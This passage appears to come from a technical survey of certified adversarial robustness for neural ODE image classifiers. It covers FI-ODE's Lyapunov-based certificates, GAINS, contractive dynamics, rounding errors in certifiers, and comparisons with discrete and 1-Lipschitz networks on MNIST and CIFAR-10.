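$$V(\eta) = 1 - \Big(\eta_y - \max_{i \ne y} \eta_i\Big).$$

$V$ is 0 when the correct class $y$ has all the probability, 1 when $y$ ties with its strongest rival, and greater than 1 when a rival has a higher probability than $y$. The states with $V = 1$ form the decision boundary. Where $y$ ties with a rival $i$, $V$ changes at the rate $f_i - f_y$, so it falls if the probability of $y$ is increasing relative to that of $i$.

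All classes tie at the start, so the starting state is on the boundary. If $V$ falls everywhere on the boundary, the state enters the correct region immediately. It can never leave, because $V$ would have to increase as the state crossed the boundary.

To cover altered images as well, $V$ must fall at a minimum rate:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \eta}^{\!\top} f(\eta, x) \;\le\; -\varepsilon\, L_V L_f \qquad \text{for every } \eta \text{ on the boundary.}$$

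Here $L_f$ is the Lipschitz constant of $f$ with respect to the image, and $L_V = \sqrt2$ is the Lipschitz constant of $V$. A perturbation of Euclidean length $\varepsilon$ changes $f$ by at most $\varepsilon L_f$, and so changes $V$'s rate of change by at most $\varepsilon L_V L_f$. If the original image satisfies the condition, $V$ cannot increase on the boundary for any image perturbed this way. With $L_f = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.141$, the correct class must gain on every tied rival at a rate of at least 0.2.

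The condition resembles the usual certificate for a network with a known Lipschitz constant $L$. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that such a network's predicted class cannot change within a Euclidean radius of $m/(\sqrt2 L)$, where $m$ is the gap between the two largest logits. FI-ODE applies this test to rates of change instead of logits, at every state on the boundary. Since $L_f$ describes a single evaluation of the dynamics network, the sensitivity does not compound over time, unlike in Grönwall's bound.

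### Training without a solver

Huang and colleagues keep $L_f$ at 1 by using orthogonal layers, which preserve Euclidean lengths, with ReLUs between them. Seven of these layers process the image, and three more combine the result with the state. A final projection replaces the network's output with the nearest vector whose entries sum to zero and satisfy $f_i \ge -\alpha(\eta_i)$, where $\alpha(0) = 0$. The first condition keeps the sum of the state's entries at 1, and the second keeps each entry from becoming negative.

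The training loss is the average of

$$\max\left\{0,\; \frac{\partial V}{\partial \eta}^{\!\top} f(\eta, x) + \kappa(V(\eta))\right\}$$

over 512 sampled states per image, where $\kappa$ sets how fast $V$ should fall. It needs only the value of $f$ at each sampled state, so no solver has to run. For the first ten epochs, the samples cover the simplex uniformly. Over the next 50, they shift to the correct region, where the certificate needs the condition to hold. Huang and colleagues describe $\kappa$ once as the required margin times $V$ and once as 2.0, so it is unclear how far beyond the certificate's requirement they trained.

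### Covering the whole boundary

A low loss at sampled states does not guarantee anything about the states between them, so Huang and colleagues certify using a grid of all boundary states whose coordinates are multiples of $1/N$. They prove that every boundary state is within $1/N$ of a grid state in each coordinate. Such a grid would not work with ordinary logits, because their decision boundary extends to infinity.

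We must also bound how much the rate of $V$ can change between grid states. With ten classes and $N = 40$, a boundary state is at most $\sqrt{10}/40 \approx 0.079$ from the nearest grid state. If $f$ also has Lipschitz constant 1 with respect to the state, the rate can change by at most $\sqrt2 \cdot 0.079 \approx 0.11$. To guarantee a rate of 0.2 everywhere, the correct class must then gain at a rate of at least 0.31 at the grid states. With $N = 20$, the requirement rises to 0.42.

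A slower alternative uses CROWN to bound the rate over a small box around each grid state. These are the results on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 0.141$:

| Bound between grid states | $N$ | Grid states | Time | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz | 20 | 367,000 | 1.03 s | 0% |
| Lipschitz | 30 | 5.5 million | 1.37 s | 27.40% |
| Lipschitz | 40 | 41.3 million | 2.8 s | 33.46% |
| CROWN | 40 | 41.3 million | 240 s | 42.27% |

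The times are apparently per image. At 240 seconds each, 10,000 test images would take almost 28 days on one graphics card, although misclassified images and those that pass the Lipschitz check do not need CROWN.

The Lipschitz version has a gap in its argument. The orthogonal layers give the network a Lipschitz constant of 1 with respect to the state, but the projection is applied after them. The projection's lower limit uses $\alpha(\eta) = 100(e^{0.02\eta} - 1)$, which has a slope of about 2, so $f$ can change about twice as fast as the state where that limit applies. The CROWN version avoids this problem because Huang and colleagues derived separate interval bounds for the projection. They do not say which version produced their MNIST results.

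### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The table includes two earlier certificates for monotone equilibrium networks, which are related to neural ODEs and output a fixed point of the network. FI-ODE extends the LyaNet training method.

| Data and radius (ℓ2) | Model | Unaltered | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Equilibrium network, Lipschitz bound | 95.60% | 94.42% | 83.09% |
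| | Equilibrium network, semialgebraic method (100 images) | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| | FI-ODE | 99.35% | 99.09% | 95.75% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | Equilibrium network, Lipschitz bound | 95.60% | 93.09% | 50.56% |
| | FI-ODE | 99.35% | 98.83% | 81.65% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | Equilibrium network, Lipschitz bound | 66.66% | 50.51% | below 7.37% |
| | Neural ODE without Lyapunov training | 69.05% | 56.94% | 16.81% |
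| | LyaNet with orthogonal layers | 73.15% | 64.87% | 41.43% |
| | LyaNet with the new sampling | 82.83% | 74.81% | 0% |
| | FI-ODE | 78.34% | 67.45% | 42.27% |

FI-ODE certifies far more images than the Lipschitz bound for equilibrium networks does. The semialgebraic method did at least as well on MNIST at 0.1, but it was so slow that its evaluation covered only 100 images.

Huang and colleagues conclude from the CIFAR-10 ablations that all the components matter, but the sizes of their effects differ greatly. Without the Lipschitz restriction, nothing can be certified. Lyapunov training also has a large effect. The new sampling raises accuracy on unaltered images by 5.2 points but certified accuracy by only 0.84 points, which could be noise because there is no measure of variation between runs.

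FI-ODE's true robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 could be anywhere between 42.27% and 67.45%. The upper limit comes from AutoAttack, a stronger test than the PGD attack used on the equilibrium networks. Some of the images that were neither certified nor successfully attacked are probably robust, because finer grids and tighter bounds each increased the number of images certified for the same network.

The CIFAR-10 radius is $36/255$, which *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) also uses as its main radius. This radius allows a change of 36 grey levels in one colour value, or of one level in each of 1,296 of the 3,072 values. So unlike the GAINS certificate on CIFAR-10, this one covers altered images that can be stored in an 8-bit file.

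GAINS limits the change to each pixel, while FI-ODE limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so these percentages are not directly comparable. But a change of Euclidean length 0.2 cannot alter any pixel by more than 0.2, so a GAINS certificate at 0.2 implies a Euclidean certificate at 0.2. The MNIST networks that Zeqiri and colleagues trained at radius 0.22 therefore have at least 79.7% certified accuracy at Euclidean radius 0.2. This is close to FI-ODE's 81.65%, even though GAINS proved robustness over a far larger region.

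### What FI-ODE gives up

FI-ODE requires an unusual architecture in which the differential equation has only ten state variables and a conventional stack of orthogonal layers does most of the image processing. The method cannot certify an existing neural ODE that evolves a large feature map, such as the running example.

The grid also limits the number of classes. With $N = 40$, it has 220 states for four classes and 41.3 million for ten. For 100 classes, it would have more than $10^{27}$.

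Like the reachable-set proofs, the theorem applies to the exact flow, and a numerical solver can cross a decision boundary that the exact flow never crosses. Let $u$ be the correct class's lead over a single rival, and suppose $du/dt = 0.2 - 15u$. The exact lead rises from 0 towards 0.013 and stays positive. Two Euler steps of size 0.2 take it to 0.04 and then to $-0.04$, so the classifier predicts the wrong class.

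FI-ODE's dynamics cannot change that abruptly. In a two-class version with the required margin of 0.2, a Lipschitz constant of 1 would ensure that the lead $u$ satisfies $du/dt \ge 0.2 - u$. An Euler step of size $h \le 1$ would then leave a lead of at least $(1-h)u + 0.2h$, which is positive. Ten classes and an adaptive solver would require a longer argument, which Huang and colleagues do not provide. Their certificate is weaker in this respect than one from GAINS, which covers the solver's own arithmetic.

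### Contractive dynamics

One could also bound the sensitivity of the whole classifier and use the logit certificate directly. Grönwall's factor for the ODE block, $e^{LT}$, is never less than 1. A sharper factor is $e^{\mu T}$, where $\mu$ is the logarithmic norm. This is the largest eigenvalue of $(J + J^\top)/2$ over all states, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the dynamics network. For $dz/dt = -z$ and $T = 1$, the sharper factor is $e^{-1}$, which is exact, while Grönwall's is $e$. *Contractivity of neural ODEs* computes the largest $\mu$ over all slopes the activation functions might have. If $\mu$ is negative, the block is contractive, so all trajectories converge towards each other.

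Contraction enlarges a certificate only if it shrinks perturbations more than the differences that separate the classes. Over unit time, the block $dz/dt = -z$ divides both by $e$. If the final layer has no bias, the logit gap and the Lipschitz constant then shrink by the same factor, and the certified radius stays the same. Enforcing contraction can also reduce accuracy, as *Approximation properties of neural ODEs* (2025) notes.

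In *Robust Classification using Contractive Hamiltonian Neural ODEs*, Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari-Trecate (2022) designed a neural ODE that is contractive for any choice of weights and tested it on noisy MNIST images. In *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* (2025), they proved that $dz/dt = \sigma(Wz + b)$ is contractive if the diagonal entries of $W$ are negative enough to outweigh the other entries in their rows and columns. When $W$ represents a 3×3 convolution, its diagonal entries are the centre weights of the filters that connect each channel to itself, so one can check the condition without constructing $W$.

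The theorem requires the slope of the activation function to be positive everywhere, which excludes ReLU. It also overstates the rate of contraction, because the condition $J + J^\top \prec -\rho I$ guarantees that distances shrink like $e^{-\rho t/2}$, not $e^{-\rho t}$. A certificate would have to use the slower rate. During training, the method only penalises violations of the condition. Zakwan and colleagues report that average accuracy improves over a plain neural ODE by up to 34% under noise and up to 30% under attack, but they do not report certified accuracy.

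*Incremental stability in $p=1$ and $p=\infty$* (2026) constructs dynamics from Lipschitz networks so that distances never grow in the 1-norm or the ∞-norm, whatever the parameters. The ∞-norm version could suit per-pixel certificates, because the largest coordinate difference between two states would be no greater after the ODE block than before it. However, as of October 2026, no contractive neural ODE classifier appears to have a published certified accuracy on images. Extending convexity-based certificates from two classes to many is also still an open problem, according to Luo and colleagues.

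### Rounding errors

Like the soundness proof for GAINS, these arguments assume exact arithmetic in both the network and the program that certifies it. They also assume the program has no bugs. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found both problems in an existing Lipschitz certifier. Rounding made it compute Lipschitz constants of 0 for networks with very small weights. A programming error made its constants far too small for an MNIST network with rescaled weights, and it reported 98.42% certified accuracy at Euclidean radius 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the images it had certified. Their own certifier computes with exact fractions, and they formally verified its code.

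The network's own computations still introduce rounding errors. Lipschitz bounds may absorb these errors because they usually overestimate sensitivity. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested the verified certifier on ordinary layered networks running in 32-bit arithmetic. On normally trained networks, the certifier issued false certificates, but only at radii of about $10^{-6}$ or less. At the usual radii, an attack restricted to valid 8-bit images did not refute any certificates.

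Murray then added one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled the effect in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it causes rounding errors large enough to affect the predicted class. The network was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at Euclidean radius 0.3. The attack refuted 24 of those certificates. On a similarly modified CIFAR-10 network, it refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

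Murray fixes this by taking the gap between logits and subtracting proven bounds on the rounding error for both the original and the altered image. The share of MNIST images certified at 0.3 falls only from 95.74% to 95.50%. On CIFAR-10 at 0.141, the radius FI-ODE uses, it falls from 46.12% to 18.90%. Comparing the network with a 64-bit run before deployment gives tighter bounds and raises the CIFAR-10 share to 32.95%.

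The corrected method covers only fully connected networks, so it doesn't yet apply to FI-ODE's convolutions and projection or to an ODE solver. For an FI-ODE network that nobody has tampered with, the solver's error is probably a bigger concern than rounding, because the required margin of 0.2 is much larger than typical 32-bit errors. Rounding is a greater risk for someone who certifies a model from an untrusted source.

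Bound propagation can also lose many certificates when it accounts for rounding. Murray also ran GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics cards, in a mode that accounts for 32-bit rounding, and it certified almost nothing on four of the five image models. A version of GAINS with the same protection might lose many of its certificates, since its bounds pass through many more operations.

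## Certified accuracy and cost against discrete residual networks

An ODE block makes certification more complicated, so it should offer something that ordinary layers of similar size do not. The main papers do not test directly whether it does. Zeqiri and colleagues did not train a discrete version of their classifier, and Huang and colleagues compared FI-ODE only with other neural ODEs and with equilibrium networks. The comparison therefore has to use published results for networks that differ in several ways, including size.

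### What counts as the same size

Replacing the ODE block in the running example with a single residual block cuts the parameter count by about 1%, from 45,866 to 45,290. The two convolutions stay, but each loses 288 weights because it no longer needs the time channel.

The two networks differ much more in computation. Each dopri5 step runs both convolutions of the dynamics network about six times. The table lists the number of weighted layers an image passes through and the number of multiplications they need, including multiplications by the zeros that pad the edges. The five-step row is an example, since the number of steps depends on the image.

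| Middle of the network | Parameters | Layers evaluated | Multiplications per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One residual block | 45,290 | 5 | 0.82 million |
| ODE block, one dopri5 step | 45,866 | 15 | 2.35 million |
| Six separate residual blocks | 137,770 | 15 | 2.29 million |
| ODE block, five dopri5 steps | 45,866 | 63 | 9.65 million |
| Thirty separate residual blocks | 581,674 | 63 | 9.37 million |

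The ODE block has as many parameters as one residual block, but at least as many layers and as much computation as six. Parameter count matters when storage is scarce, but the number of layers is more relevant to certification because bounds usually loosen with each layer. A discrete network could match the ODE block's parameter count and depth without an adaptive solver by reusing one set of weights in all its blocks.

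### Certified accuracy at per-pixel radii

Melis and colleagues collected recent results for discrete networks, many of them from CTBENCH, and added results for their own method, AD-CERT. Almost all of these results are for CNN7, a 7-layer convolutional network without residual connections. CNN7 is far larger than the running example, and networks of this type typically have millions of parameters. One fully connected layer in the networks of Shi and colleagues has 32,768 inputs, so two of its neurons together have more weights than the entire running example.

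The table shows results for plain interval training and AD-CERT. It also includes SortNet, a specialised architecture whose outputs cannot change faster than its inputs, where SortNet did best. The GAINS results are for the first 1,000 test images, and the others are for the full test sets.

| Data and radius (ℓ∞) | Network and training | Unaltered | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Neural ODE, GAINS | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
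| | CNN7, intervals | 98.87% | – | 98.26% |
| | CNN7, AD-CERT | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | Neural ODE, GAINS | 91.8% | 84.5% | 79.7% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | CNN7, intervals | 98.54% | – | 93.80% |
| | CNN7, AD-CERT | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | Neural ODE, GAINS | 60.8% | 57.6% | 57.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN7, intervals | 67.49% | – | 55.99% |
| | CNN7, AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
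| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN7, intervals | 48.51% | – | 35.28% |
| | CNN7, AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| | SortNet | 54.84% | – | 40.39% |

Only the first group has matching radii, but a certificate at one radius also covers every smaller one. The AD-CERT network for MNIST at 0.3 therefore has at least 93.98% certified accuracy at 0.2, at least 14 points higher than GAINS. On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT's certified accuracy at 2/255, about eight times the GAINS radius, is higher than the GAINS network's accuracy on unaltered images.

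On MNIST at 0.1, the discrete network has a certified accuracy of 98.53%, which is 9.5 points higher than that of GAINS. It also exceeds the adversarially trained neural ODE's accuracy under attack (95.4%), so neither a weak attack nor a loose verifier can explain the gap. The sampling error in the GAINS result, about one point, is also too small to explain it.

There is no such comparison for FashionMNIST, where GAINS certified 62.5% of images at a perturbation radius of 0.1. Melis and colleagues instead used TinyImageNet, a harder dataset of small colour photographs in 200 classes, as their third dataset and certified 28.19% of its images at 1/255.

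### Where the lost accuracy goes

An image does not count towards certified accuracy if the network misclassifies it without an attack, if an attack succeeds, or if the attack fails but the verifier cannot prove robustness. The shares of images in each group for MNIST at 0.1 are as follows.

| Share of test images | GAINS | AD-CERT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified when unaltered | 4.5% | 0.75% | 3.75 points |
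| Correct, but an attack succeeds | 4.0% | 0.70% | 3.30 points |
| Correct, neither attacked nor certified | 2.5% | 0.02% | 2.48 points |
| Total not certified | 11.0% | 1.47% | 9.53 points |

A perfect verifier would recover at most the 2.5% in the third row. The solver's branching paths and the looseness of linear bounds can therefore explain only about a quarter of the gap at verification time. The other three quarters come from the trained network itself. (AD-CERT's figures come from AutoAttack and those for GAINS from PGD, so a stronger attack might move some GAINS images from the third row to the second.)

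Comparing adversarially trained networks helps separate the causes of the gap, because their training uses no bounds. AD-CERT starts from an adversarially trained teacher network, which kept 98.97% accuracy under attack at 0.1. The adversarially trained neural ODE kept 95.4%, so 3.6 points of the gap appear even without certified training. Model size, the solver and the details of training are possible causes of this part.

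The remaining 6 points come from the move to certified training. The neural ODE fell from 95.4% attacked accuracy to 89.0% certified accuracy, while the discrete network fell only from 98.97% to 98.53%. This calculation assumes that attacks measure both adversarially trained networks equally well, but PGD has a poor record with adaptive solvers. If PGD overestimated the neural ODE's accuracy, the first part of the gap is larger and this part is smaller.

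Robustness can be hard to prove for networks other than neural ODEs too. Melis and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on the first ten images for each teacher, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and it verified none.

### Negative weights in the solver

The solver could make interval training much harder than it is for a residual network. A residual block adds its output to its input once, whereas a dopri5 step combines several evaluations of $g$, some with negative weights. Interval arithmetic adds up the widths of their intervals even where the values almost cancel.

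The weights are large. To find the state at which it makes the fifth evaluation, dopri5 adds the step size $h$ times

$$2.95\,g_1 - 11.60\,g_2 + 9.82\,g_3 - 0.29\,g_4$$

to the current state, where $g_1, \dots, g_4$ are the earlier evaluations. The weights sum to 0.89, so if all four evaluations are equal, the state moves by $0.89\,h\,g$. But their absolute values sum to 24.7, so an interval of width $w$ for each evaluation becomes one of width $24.7\,h\,w$.

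The table gives the factor by which the interval's width changes over a whole solve of the simple equation $dz/dt = -z$, from time 0 to time 1.

| Steps | Euler | dopri5 | Exact flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.25 | 44.7 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 18.0 | 0.37 |

Linear bounds avoid this problem here, but GAINS trains on intervals alone. Training can keep the intervals narrow most easily by weakening the dynamics. With $dz/dt = -0.1z$, two dopri5 steps widen the interval by a factor of only 1.26, but then the block hardly changes the state and contributes little to the classification.

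This would explain why certified training reduces the neural ODE's accuracy so much more than a discrete network's. But Zeqiri and colleagues did not test this explanation, since they used Euler's method only for the warm-up. If it is right, a neural ODE trained throughout with Euler steps should reach a higher certified accuracy than one trained with dopri5.

### Shared weights and model size

The shared weights could also hurt certification. In a discrete network, the first blocks can mix information from different parts of the image, and the later ones can keep the bounds tight. The dynamics network must do both with one set of weights, apart from what it learns from the time channel. But sharing does not prevent high accuracy on unaltered images, where the adversarially trained neural ODE reached 99.2%. Testing a discrete network with shared weights and fixed steps would show whether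 sharing hurts certification.

The same 99.2% shows that 45,866 parameters are enough to classify the digits, but they may be too few to do so with tight bounds. If a narrow network can't use a feature because the feature's interval is too wide, it has few others to use instead. Training GAINS with 64 or 128 channels would test this, but Zeqiri and colleagues report only one width for images.

### Training methods and tuning

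Newer certified training methods explain very little of the gap on MNIST, even though GAINS uses an older style. Plain interval training already gives CNN7 98.26% at 0.1, and the six methods listed by Melis and colleagues all fall between 98.14% and 98.53%.

They matter more on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 9 points higher than that of plain interval training, and its accuracy on unaltered images is almost 12 points higher. At 8/255, its certified accuracy is only about half a point higher.

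The newer methods give the interval loss much less weight. AD-CERT minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}}$ is the loss on the interval bounds. The first term measures how far the student's class probabilities on an attacked image are from the teacher's on the unaltered one. When Melis and colleagues varied $\alpha$ on TinyImageNet, they tried values from 0.0005 to 0.05. Lowering it raised accuracy on unaltered images, and at first certified accuracy as well, before certified accuracy collapsed. GAINS gives its interval loss a final weight of 2/3.

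One could also train a neural ODE this way, by running the attack through the solver and adding a small interval loss over the sampled paths. Certifying the trained model would be harder. De Palma notes that the newer methods rely on branch-and-bound verification after training because their networks have looser bounds. GAINS has no branch and bound, so it might leave many more images undecided.

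Tuning could account for several points. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, reached 64.60% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 in the original work, but 59.80% when Melis and colleagues retrained it in their common setup, with a different teacher and AD-CERT's settings. Since one method varied by almost 5 points between two careful implementations, a single group's first attempt with a new solver probably has room for improvement. Discrete networks have had years of tuning, and Melis and colleagues chose CTBENCH's figures because they are generally higher than those in the original papers.

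### Residual layers that come from a flow

For Euclidean perturbations, the natural competitors of FI-ODE are 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output never changes by more than the input does. Some of them use residual layers that are themselves solver steps. Brau and colleagues describe the convex potential layer,

$$z' = z - \frac{2}{\|\theta\|_2^2}\,\theta^\top \mathrm{ReLU}(\theta z + b),$$

where $\|\theta\|_2$ is the largest singular value of the weight matrix. This is one Euler step of size $h = 2/\|\theta\|_2^2$ for the equation $dz/dt = -\theta^\top \mathrm{ReLU}(\theta z + b)$. The right-hand side is minus the gradient of a convex function, so the state moves downhill on a bowl-shaped surface, and two states that follow it never move apart.

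The step size ensures that the Euler step has the same property. If two inputs differ by $d$, the outputs of the ReLUs differ by $D\theta d$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1. After the step, the states differ by

$$(I - h\,\theta^\top D\,\theta)\, d .$$

The eigenvalues of $\theta^\top D\theta$ lie between 0 and $\|\theta\|_2^2$, so the eigenvalues of the matrix in brackets lie between $1 - h\|\theta\|_2^2 = -1$ and 1. The step therefore cannot lengthen $d$. The one-dimensional example from the introduction, $z' = z - \tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(2z-1)$, is a layer of this form with half the maximum step size.

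In this design the guarantee applies to the discrete step that the program computes, apart from rounding, so there is no solver error. The guarantee depends on an accurate value of $\|\theta\|_2$, and Brau and colleagues warn that the power method, the usual way to estimate it, approaches the true value from below. An estimate that is 1% too low makes the step 2% too long. One layer could then increase the distance between two inputs by about 4%, and twenty such layers could more than double it. A related design, the SLL layer, instead divides by sums of absolute entries of $\theta^\top\theta$, which need no estimate.

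A network made of such layers needs a logit gap of $\sqrt2 \cdot 0.141 \approx 0.2$ to certify an image at Euclidean radius 0.141, which can be checked with a single forward pass. FI-ODE's best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at this radius is 42.27%, and certification took 240 seconds per image.

That means 1-Lipschitz networks take much less computation to certify, but it does not establish which approach certifies more images. Brau and colleagues deliberately do not rank the layers by performance, because the best choice depends on the memory, the architecture and the radius. Their closest measurement covers one CIFAR-10 image, which a 1-Lipschitz network certified to a radius of about 0.24, while an ordinary 56-layer residual network changed its prediction at a distance of about 0.07.

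Murray's CIFAR-10 network allows a rough comparison. Before the correction for rounding, the certifier accepted 46.12% of the images at 0.141, which is close to FI-ODE's result even though the network is fully connected and has no convolutions. This share may include misclassified images, so it could overstate certified accuracy.

A fair ranking would also have to compare networks trained on the same data. According to Brau and colleagues, adding artificially generated images has raised the certified accuracy of 1-Lipschitz networks by up to 8 points.

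### The cost of training

Zeqiri and colleagues published no running times, so this comparison uses operation counts. Interval propagation takes about twice as many operations as an ordinary pass. For the version with one residual block, an ordinary pass and an interval pass together need 2.5 million multiplications per image. GAINS samples up to 4.1 paths per image on average. If each path takes one dopri5 step, the total is about 18 million multiplications, or seven times as many. With five steps per path, it is about 86 million, or 35 times as many.

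These figures leave out rejected steps and the backward pass, which adds computation for both networks. Following only the unaltered image's path, which did almost as well in the ablations, lowers the factor of seven to three. Six separate residual blocks would need 6.9 million multiplications, about the same as that single path. With one step per path, depth therefore accounts for less than a third of the extra computation, and sampling several paths accounts for the rest.

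The best discrete methods also need extra computation. AD-CERT, for example, requires a PGD attack on every training image and an adversarially trained teacher, in addition to the interval bounds.

### The cost of certification

We can measure the computation needed for linear bounds by counting layer substitutions, as for an unrolled solver. The running example with one residual block has four ReLU layers and needs 10 substitutions. With one dopri5 step it has 14 ReLU layers and needs 105, and with five steps it has 62 and needs 1,953. These counts cover a single path. Each further vertex in the trajectory graph adds twelve ReLU layers, and GAINS repeats the linear bound computation for three choices of slope.

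This doesn't mean that GAINS takes hundreds of times as long in practice, because discrete networks trained with the newer methods also need branch and bound. The running time of branch and bound varies enormously between images, because it stops early if the first bounds are good enough and can otherwise run until the time limit. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the time limits within one benchmark in the field's annual contest may add up to no more than six hours, which allows, for example, 3.6 minutes for each of 100 images.

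Discrete networks also have the advantage that the competition tests their verifiers against each other. Several independent tools run on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost, and a wrong answer loses 150 points while a correct one earns 10. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. This is a good way to find bugs in verifiers. GAINS has had no comparable test, because no second tool is known to certify the same solver.

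The contest's fifth-placed entry, NNV, supports neural ODEs through the reachability methods of Manzanas Lopez and colleagues. But those methods bound the exact flow, so they could not confirm or refute a GAINS certificate.

### Whether images need an ODE block

The case for neural ODEs is strongest on data with irregular timing. Zeqiri and colleagues also tested GAINS on PhysioNet, a collection of 8,000 intensive care records, each covering up to 48 hours of irregularly timed measurements. A neural ODE suits this problem because its solver can stop at the time of each measurement, which a network with a fixed number of layers has no natural way to do.

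In one task, the model predicts a patient's last measurement without seeing data from the preceding 24 hours. Zeqiri and colleagues call a prediction robust if its worst-case error is less than 1.1 times its ordinary error plus 0.01. For perturbations of up to 0.1 (in standard deviations, for most measurements), GAINS certified 89.4% of the predictions when it had trained the model at radius 0.2, and none after standard training. GAINS training raised the average error by only 5%, from 0.512 to 0.537.

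This criterion is somewhat easier for inaccurate models to meet, since a larger ordinary error allows a larger worst-case error. The comparison also lacks a discrete forecasting model, but continuous time is part of the task here.

An image has no time axis, so the interval from 0 to 1 in the running example is a design choice. Classifying the image doesn't require the state at any intermediate time, so ordinary layers can do the same job.

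Lower memory use is another common argument for neural ODEs. Chen and colleagues showed that training can recover earlier states by solving the equation backwards instead of storing them. Interval bounds do not benefit in the same way, because running interval arithmetic backwards widens the intervals again instead of restoring them. The saving would also be small in this network, where the twelve convolutions in a dopri5 step produce 6,144 numbers per image, or about 13 megabytes for a batch of 512.

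Finally, users can adjust a neural ODE's depth after training, loosening the solver's tolerance to save computation or tightening it for accuracy. A GAINS certificate removes most of this freedom. The solver can still take fewer steps on easy images, but changing its settings requires certifying every image again.
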